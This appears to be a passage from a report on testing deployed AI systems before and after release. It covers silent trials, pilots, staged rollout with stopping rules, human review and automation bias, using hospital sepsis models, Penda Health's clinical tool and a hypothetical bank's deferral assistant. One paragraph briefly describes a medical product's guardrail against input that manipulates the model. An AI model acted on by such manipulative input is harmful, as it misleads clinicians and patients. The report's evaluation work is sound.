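Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalisations, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts.

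Among 1,000 hospital patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, a model with that record would raise alerts on 180. About 23 of those 180 would have sepsis and 157 would not, while another 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert. A silent trial on 1,000 admissions would have been enough to reveal the problem. With 70 sepsis cases, the 95 per cent margin of error on the share caught is about 11 percentage points, so the hospital would have estimated that share at between 22 and 44 per cent.

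A silent trial could also have shown whether the alerts came in time to help. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a possible reason for its poor results. A doctor learns little from a score that rises because they have already ordered antibiotics. A hospital could have recorded the times of alerts and orders and counted how often an alert followed an order.

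Michigan was not an isolated case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* concludes that Epic's models generally performed worse in outside studies than in the company's own reports, and that results varied widely. The developer's upper figure may have been quite accurate for some hospitals, but a hospital could only find out whether it was one of them by testing the model on its own patients.

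Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This is a substantial improvement, but hospitals still need to test the model locally. To catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the encounters flagged at these settings were false alarms.

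Even the 60 per cent figure overstates the share of sepsis cases caught at Michigan. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent means catching 42 per cent of the total.

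Wong and colleagues collected their data while the hospitals were already acting on the second version's alerts. This complicates the result because the study counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of tests and antibiotics that doctors had ordered. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the model can seem to have predicted something it helped to cause. The researchers considered silent tests of both versions ideal but not feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the distortion was limited. A deployer can avoid the problem by running a silent trial before anyone relies on the system.

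In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What reviews of silent trials have found

Few studies examine medical AI after development. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found only 18 studies that met its criteria. These included silent trials, monitoring of live systems and studies of hospital governance. Two of them, including the infant kidney study, ran a model on live data without showing clinicians its output. The paper also describes a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use inconsistent terms and report their methods in different ways. That review found no formal guidance on running such trials in health care.

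Silent trials are more common for systems that warn of a patient's decline. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* found that 71 per cent of the groups developing such systems reported silent or prospective evaluations. The silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Half the groups ran small clinical trials, averaging about ten months. Every group that reported lower hospital mortality had run a small trial, and three-quarters of them had also tested silently. This does not show that testing saved lives, because hospitals that test carefully may also do other things better.

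Researchers examine workflow and users much less often than accuracy. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, most of which used past data. Thirty-two reported only technical measures. Eleven described how the system fitted into clinicians' work, and six reported how often clinicians used it, with rates from 45 to 89 per cent of eligible cases. At the lower rate, clinicians would not use even an accurate system in more than half of eligible cases, and accuracy scores do not measure use.

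### What a pilot adds

A pilot can measure how staff use the assistant's output, because they see it and decide what to do with it. The bank might give the assistant to four of its officers for three months and compare their decisions, time per request and complaints with those of colleagues who work without it. It should choose the four at random rather than ask for volunteers. Assigning the assistant by officer rather than by request also makes sense, because an officer who has seen it mention a customer's deferral history may start to look for that history in files handled without the assistant too.

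Assigning by officer makes the evidence weaker than the number of requests suggests, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each officer handles m requests and the correlation between two requests handled by the same officer is ρ, statisticians divide the number of requests by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the four officers handle 75 requests each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.05, or 4.7, so the 300 requests carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. With twenty officers handling 15 requests each, the design effect would be 1.7, and the 300 requests would be equivalent to about 176 independent ones. The bank therefore learns more by spreading the same number of requests across more officers, although training them costs more.

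The pilot can also make human review look more effective than it will be later, because officers may read drafts closely in the first month but less closely in the sixth, after seeing hundreds of good ones.

### Penda Health in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Its AI Consult tool reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and warns of possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared about 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study.

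The results depended on how Penda introduced the tool as well as on the model. An earlier language-model assistant had led to some improvements in care, but Penda concluded that the tool had to give advice at the key decisions without sending clinicians too many alerts. Penda also worked closely with clinicians to increase use. Korom and colleagues say that their results required both a tool that fitted the workflow and active encouragement to use it. Another clinic that installs the same software but does little to encourage its use should therefore not expect a 16 per cent reduction.

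*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network that tested whether patients did better. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an almost identical tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The table shows the main results.

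| Result | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant. Plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

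The officers with the tool did keep better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. This fits with the fall in errors in the earlier study. However, measures that judge care from the notes call for caution, because a tool that improves the notes can make the care look better.

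Agweyu and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious type of alert. Experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of these cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Nobody in this trial received extra incentives to use the tool, and officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. A silent trial could have measured the quality of the advice but not how often officers would follow it fully.

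Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A bank's pilot of 300 requests is far less able to rule out rare harms.

### Widening the release in steps

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends piloting a system only after it has met its test criteria, and running the pilot with explicit human approval, limited permissions and a tested fallback. After its pilot, the bank could give the assistant 5 per cent of requests, then 25 per cent, then all of them. At 2,000 requests a month, the assistant would handle 100, then 500, then 2,000.

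With a stopping rule, the bank decides in advance what will make it pause or withdraw the assistant. It might pause at once after a single serious event, such as an error in a draft that leads to a wrongful refusal for a customer in financial difficulty. For less serious errors, the bank needs to set a limit on the number, because even an acceptable system will produce some.

Suppose the bank tolerates wrong reasons in up to 1 per cent of drafts. It plans to check 300 drafts at each step and stop the release if it finds seven or more errors. At a true error rate of 1 per cent, it would expect three errors and have about a 3 per cent chance of stopping. That chance rises to 39 per cent at a true rate of 2 per cent and about 80 per cent at 3 per cent. To catch more systems that exceed the limit, the bank could check more drafts or stop at five errors, though stopping at five would also halt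 acceptable systems more often.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the bank tests each week's drafts separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in ten weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Staff who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore the rule. It is better to fix the number of checks beforehand and require stronger evidence for an alarm at each one, while keeping the immediate stop for serious harm.

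The bank should count errors in the drafts as well as in the letters it sends. If officers correct every wrong draft at the 5 per cent step, the letters will show no errors, but the same officers may not be able to correct every wrong draft when there are twenty times as many drafts to check.

Some harm also appears only after a release step has ended. A customer who wrongly believes that interest stops during a three-month payment break may not complain until payments resume. By then, a bank that moves from 5 per cent to full use in eight weeks will have sent the same confusing letter to thousands of people. It can avoid this by waiting to expand until the first group's payments resume or, with less delay, by phoning some of those customers during the break to ask what they expect to pay.

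Before each step, the bank should test the fallback by switching the assistant off for a day and confirming that officers can still handle the requests. It should also check that the switch controls access as intended. In the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool and affected 45 consultations before the team corrected it.

### Tests with a regulator's support

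Towers (2026), a head of department at the FCA, describes the regulator's AI Live Testing, which lets financial firms try AI services in real conditions with support from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The first group began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, these firms looked at uses such as help resolving debts, which is close to the deferral assistant's work. A second group began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. Its projects include AI agents that make payments, insights into consumers' credit scores and the detection of money laundering.

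The FCA has not yet published an evaluation of the scheme. It promised one for the first quarter of 2027 in *FS25/5*, its statement on the scheme's design. Until then, outsiders cannot tell which faults the live tests found, or whether any firm stopped a release because of them. The FCA planned for about five to ten firms in each group, so even the evaluation will cover a small number of applications, from firms that applied to take part.

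The AI Airlock, run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, lets developers of medical AI work with the regulator to examine how existing rules apply to their products. A pilot with four case studies ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and a second phase with seven products followed until March 2026. Four of the seven took part only in simulation workshops. For the other three, the Airlock offered a virtual environment and a real-world one. Neither was to affect patients' care, according to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*, so the real-world tests were closer to silent trials than to pilots.

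MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of two safety mechanisms in TORTUS, a product that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Both were tested offline and then in a shadow run on real use. The first removes invented content and worked well in both settings. The second blocks attempts to manipulate the model through its input. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output offline but made no significant difference in the shadow run, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the product.

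The second mechanism still has some value, since an attack could come. But a developer who relied on the offline result would have expected the mechanism to solve a problem that mostly had other causes. About 39 per cent of real notes contained output outside the product's intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20 per cent with them. For instance, a product meant only to document a consultation may suggest a diagnosis, which could bring it under stricter rules.

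These are the developer's own measurements. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency advised on the approach, but the participants carried out all the tests and analyses themselves. The unflattering results are probably more reliable than the favourable ones, because a company has little motive to make its own results look worse.

### Exposing people to an unproven system

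Critics object that pilots use real people to find a system's faults. A customer who asks a bank for a payment break has not volunteered for an experiment, may not know that software drafted the reply, and may be unable to cope with a mistake.

The usual reply is that somebody has to be first. If the assistant gets 3 per cent of drafts wrong, a step with 100 requests a month produces three wrong drafts, compared with 60 in an immediate full release. Officers working alone also make errors, so refusing to use the assistant would not remove them. In the MHRA's workshops, clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99 per cent accuracy in their own transcription.

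This reply is convincing only if the bank has already done what it can without exposing anyone to risk, and if it can learn something from the pilot. A pilot with no comparison group and no stopping rule exposes customers to the same risk as a well-designed one, and the bank may learn nothing from it. Patients in the Penda trial had stronger protection. They gave written consent, officers remained free to disregard the advice, and independent reviewers examined serious adverse events. A bank is unlikely to seek written consent for each letter, but it can tell customers about the assistant, offer a reply from an officer who does not use it, and promise to put right any loss that a wrong letter causes.

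*Transforming sepsis management* raises the opposite concern about silent trials, that patients may miss out on information that could have changed their care. Before the trial, however, the hospital has no good evidence that the model's flags are right, and the first Epic model shows how many could be wrong. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the care team to review the most serious flags quickly, with a rule for when to alert the team. Analysts then have to mark the cases where the team was alerted, because those cases no longer show what would have happened without the model.

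Silent trials usually face lighter ethical review. In the United States they typically qualify for expedited review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although the ethics board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that when NHS hospitals tested a chest X-ray tool with its output hidden, their governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation.

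Deciding who should enter a pilot first is harder. Leaving out customers in financial difficulty protects them from early faults, but it also leaves the bank with no evidence about them when it opens the assistant to everyone. The Penda trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, for good reason, so it provides no evidence of how the tool performs for them. The bank could start with simpler requests, then add customers in difficulty as a separate step, with a second officer checking every letter before it goes out.

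## Human review of individual decisions

A second officer who checks every letter protects customers only if that officer notices the mistakes. Experiments with doctors suggest that competent people often approve well-written drafts that contain mistakes. Before the hypothetical bank uses the assistant for all 2,000 monthly requests, it has to decide which drafts its staff will review, and then test how well they catch mistakes.

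### Who looks at which decisions

The most thorough arrangement is for an officer to accept or change every draft before the letter goes out. The bank could instead send most letters automatically and have officers review only the drafts that a rule or an LLM judge has flagged as doubtful, plus a random sample of the rest.

In the loosest arrangement, a supervisor reads no drafts before they take effect but watches totals and alerts and can stop the system. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes the central bank's interest in such controls for trading, where software acts too fast for anyone to approve each order. A stop switch works best against a sudden fault. A supervisor at the invented bank could halt the assistant within the hour if refusals doubled overnight, but would have no reason to act if one draft in twenty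 were wrong every day, because the totals would look much like last month's.

### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 drafts, or 5 per cent, are wrong. Officers check every draft and catch and correct 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so 40 wrong drafts go out. They also wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 1,900 sound drafts, which adds 38 wrong decisions. The bank then sends out 78 wrong decisions a month instead of 100.

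In general, let N be the number of drafts, e the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch, and f the share of sound drafts that they wrongly overturn. Then:

wrong decisions = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if ce is greater than (1 − e)f. With the officers in this example, the assistant's error rate must be above about 3.2 per cent. If developers cut that rate to 1 per cent, there would be 20 wrong decisions without review and about 48 with the same officers reviewing the drafts. Real officers would probably overturn fewer drafts as the drafts improved, but the bank would have to check this.

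Reviewing fewer drafts can even give better results. The LLM judge in the earlier example flags 80 per cent of faulty drafts and 5 per cent of good ones. Here it would flag 175 drafts, of which 80 would be faulty and 95 good.

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts caught | Sound drafts overturned | Wrong decisions sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Officers check all 2,000 drafts | 60 | 38 | 78 |
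| Officers check the 175 flagged drafts | 48 | 2 | 54 |

Reviewing 2,000 drafts at forty seconds each takes officers about 22 hours. If they spent that time only on the flagged drafts, they would have more than seven minutes for each and might well catch more than 60 per cent of the wrong ones. But a flag may make them too ready to overturn sound drafts, and they would not see the 20 wrong drafts that the judge passes.

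These totals count all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. If the officers mostly catch wrongful refusals, and the errors they introduce are mostly harmless changes of wording or reason, the drop from 100 to 78 greatly understates the value of review. As in its tests, the bank could review every refusal to a customer in financial difficulty, as well as the flagged drafts.

### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

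The 60 per cent catch rate is invented, and the closest real measurement is lower. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Ninety per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

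If the bank's officers had that catch rate and still overturned 2 per cent of sound drafts, they would issue about 105 wrong decisions a month, slightly more than with no review. However, the study was a narrow test, with only four faulty drafts. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians trusted the drafts too much or would have made the same mistakes writing the replies themselves.

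A randomised trial can isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

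| Result | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the three altered cases, first-choice accuracy in those cases fell by about 37 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

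A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same error independently rather than deferred to the software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software generated diagnostic suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' own first diagnosis matched it 56 per cent of the time if they could see it and 39 per cent if they could not. Much of the agreement therefore reflected errors the doctors would have made anyway. The 17-point difference is consistent with automation bias but was not statistically significant.

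The doctors still did better overall with the software. They included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of assisted consultations and 62 per cent of unassisted ones. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the drop in accuracy may differ in ordinary work.

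*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found much weaker signs of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies with clear effects had used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The use of such workers cannot fully explain the bias, because the physicians in Pakistan were doing something close to their normal work.

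In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these switches, 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one and 29 corrected a wrong one. The paper reports the rate of automation bias as 7 per cent of all assessments. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, since this bias can occur only in those cases.

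### Training, warnings and presentation

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The problem persisted despite this training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether training reduces the problem.

The evidence is better for cues at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of accuracy based on three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. According to Veeva's copy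 of the trial's registry entry, published under the same title, the light was green only when the models agreed completely, and a safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

The trial tested the cues together, so either might account for the gain. Like a panel of LLM judges, the traffic lights can also give false reassurance when all the models make the same mistake.

General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. But the participants were 175 university students sorting invented tissue samples. A warning may also lose its effect on an officer who sees it two thousand times.

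The way a system presents its answer can greatly affect a reviewer's decision. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30 per cent of the time if it came with this reasoning, and 63 to 80 per cent of the time if it headed a list of five possible diagnoses.

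Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors. Their figures make this uncertain, because radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses 25 to 31 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

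*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. An explanation in the deferral draft would therefore help most if each statement linked to the relevant line of the policy or the customer's file. The paper also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first would take up much of the time the assistant saves, so the bank might require it only for refusals to customers in difficulty. It would not always prevent over-reliance, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimates first.

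Seeing the results of decisions may not teach reviewers which AI suggestions to distrust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictional patients, whom an AI system had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. The drug in fact worked equally well for both groups. Although the physicians saw the outcome each time, they gave the drug to 89 per cent of patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of those labelled slightly sensitive. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

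Because the physicians followed the labels, they treated fewer patients in the second group and saw fewer recoveries there, which probably limited what they could learn. The bank's officers would have even less evidence to learn from, because if they accept a wrongful refusal, they never find out how the customer would have managed with a payment break.

### When a person makes the result worse

A large body of experiments fits the calculation in which the same officers improve a poor assistant's decisions and worsen a good one's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the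 scores.

Adding AI produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (0.46), but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With the same design and AI accuracy, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent, less than the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

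Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and got a similar pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The analysis cannot show that this division caused the improvement, but it supports having ordinary code apply the bank's twelve-month rule while officers look for things like signs of distress in the customer's message.

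These averages are not enough to decide whether a bank should drop human review. Where law or policy rules out fully automatic decisions, the relevant comparison is between an officer working with the AI and an officer working alone, and the officer with the AI usually performs better.

### What reviewers need

Like an LLM judge, an officer needs the customer's whole file to notice what the lookup missed, and reading a file takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, 2,000 deferral drafts would take 150 hours a month, about one officer's full-time work. A bank that budgets 22 hours gives officers about 40 seconds per draft, which is too little time to read the file. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not give in to wrong advice more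 often, but when they did, their errors were larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If an officer can accept a draft with one click but has to complete five fields to change it, the bank should expect officers to accept too many drafts. A simple remedy is to require the same short note whether the officer accepts the draft or changes it.

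Reviewers also need to know the work well enough to disagree. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow incorrect advice. New staff are therefore a poor choice for checking drafts, even if the task seems like good training.

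Finally, an officer must be free to overrule the draft without asking a manager or being penalised. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with the power to override, but penalties can come from elsewhere. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept advice that seems wrong. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. At the bank, the penalty might simply be a target of 90 drafts an hour, which leaves 40 seconds for each.

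### Review in name only

Lawsuits in the United States accuse health insurers of letting review become a formality. In a 2023 lawsuit, Cigna customers alleged that its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the suit, software had already picked out the claims by comparing diagnoses with procedures, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed this account and said the process used simple sorting technology, not AI.

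A suit against UnitedHealth the same year alleged that staff had to keep close to a program's forecasts of how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital, and risked discipline if they deviated. The company denied that the program made coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not find that the review was nominal. Neither case involved a language model, but a bank could create the same conditions with one by combining high volume, one-click approval and pressure to agree.

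Reviewers can also undermine human review by handing their work to AI. McClune cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A log of their work would still have shown a person's name beside every grade.

### Whether review is a safeguard

A "human in the loop" is someone who takes part in each decision. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had questioned whether this was a dependable control. They suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Industry participants had already told the Bank that the approach was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told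 ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a person for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). This objection is about speed and volume, so it is very strong for software that trades or makes payments all day but much weaker for 2,000 letters a month.

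Others in finance still see human review as useful. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop that listed human review, adversarial testing and auditable records among the features that can make generative AI easier to explain. In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event also stressed keeping a person involved, and asks how long that will last.

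The most favourable figures come from medicine, where human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, according to *For the record*. Clinicians who check their own dictation have an advantage because they know what they said, whereas a credit officer has usually never spoken to the customer and can compare the draft only with the file.

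Holding a senior manager accountable for the whole deferral process does not replace review, because the manager still needs some way to find wrong decisions, preferably before they harm customers. A customer wrongly refused a deferral might, for example, sell a car to make the payment. But the regulators' doubts about review are justified wherever a firm's only evidence is that somebody clicked "approve". A bank should rely on its reviewers to correct errors only to the extent that it has measured them doing so.

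### Testing the reviewers

A tester can measure how many errors officers catch by mixing drafts with known faults into the normal queue. The software stops these letters from going out, whatever the officer decides. The faults should resemble those the assistant made in its silent trial, because officers who reliably notice a misspelt name may still miss a deferral that ignores a letter from the spring.

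If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is plausibly between about 45 and 75 per cent. This range is precise enough to show that officers miss many errors, but any single officer's results would provide very little information about that officer's catch rate.

Planted errors should also be rare. The two trials with ChatGPT put errors in half of the cases, and Biro and colleagues put them in more than a fifth of the drafts. Officers who see mostly good drafts for weeks may pay less attention, so these studies could overstate how many errors people catch at work. Planting 50 errors among 6,000 drafts over three months would raise the error rate by less than one percentage point.

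To estimate how often officers wrongly overturn sound drafts, which planted errors cannot measure, a senior officer can take a sample of overridden drafts and compare the original and changed versions without knowing which is which, as in the silent trial. The bank could also give officers some requests without a draft, as Cusacovich and colleagues did by hiding suggestions. If officers make the same mistakes without a draft, the cause is probably unclear policy or poor training, and warnings about AI will not help.

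The bank should tell officers that it plants errors, but not when. It should also use the results to change workloads and screens rather than to discipline people. An officer who could lose a bonus over a missed error will start overturning anything doubtful, and the number of wrongly overturned drafts will rise well above 38.

### What override rates can and cannot tell

Many deployers will look first at the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject, because software can count it automatically. In the terms used earlier:

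override rate = ce + (1 − e)f

One number cannot reveal three unknowns. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* sorts people's responses to advice into four groups, according to whether the advice was right and whether they accepted it. For the bank's officers, the groups look like this:

| | Officer accepts the draft | Officer overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound draft | 1,862 | 38 |
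| Wrong draft | 40 | 60 |

The officers override 98 drafts, or 4.9 per cent. This rate does not show how many wrong drafts they catch, even though it is close to the 5 per cent of drafts that are wrong. More careful officers, who caught 90 per cent of wrong drafts and overturned only 0.4 per cent of sound ones, would have the same override rate but send out only about 18 wrong decisions instead of 78.

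Counting every edit as an override can also overstate how often reviewers correct errors. In Biro and colleagues' study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians left each error in place, while epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 35 to 45 per cent of them sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians changed something but left the error. Reviewers should record whether they changed the decision, a fact or only the wording.

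A high override rate can reflect distrust of the tool rather than careful review. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, reports that clinicians ignored many beneficial recommendations after unsuitable ones had made them lose confidence in the tool. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the AI's drafts have improved or that reviewers have stopped reading them. Planting errors in some drafts can show which is happening.

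Extreme values are more informative. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and an officer approves 200 in a row without a change, the chance that all 200 were sound is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,000. The officer has almost certainly let some errors through, and the manager should find out whether the cause is the officer, the screen or the forty-second review time.

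## Monitoring live answers and re-testing after changes

An officer who approves 200 drafts in a row may have stopped reading them. If the assistant then starts making more mistakes, the approvals will look the same. So the bank also needs evidence about the live drafts from a source other than the officers who approve them.

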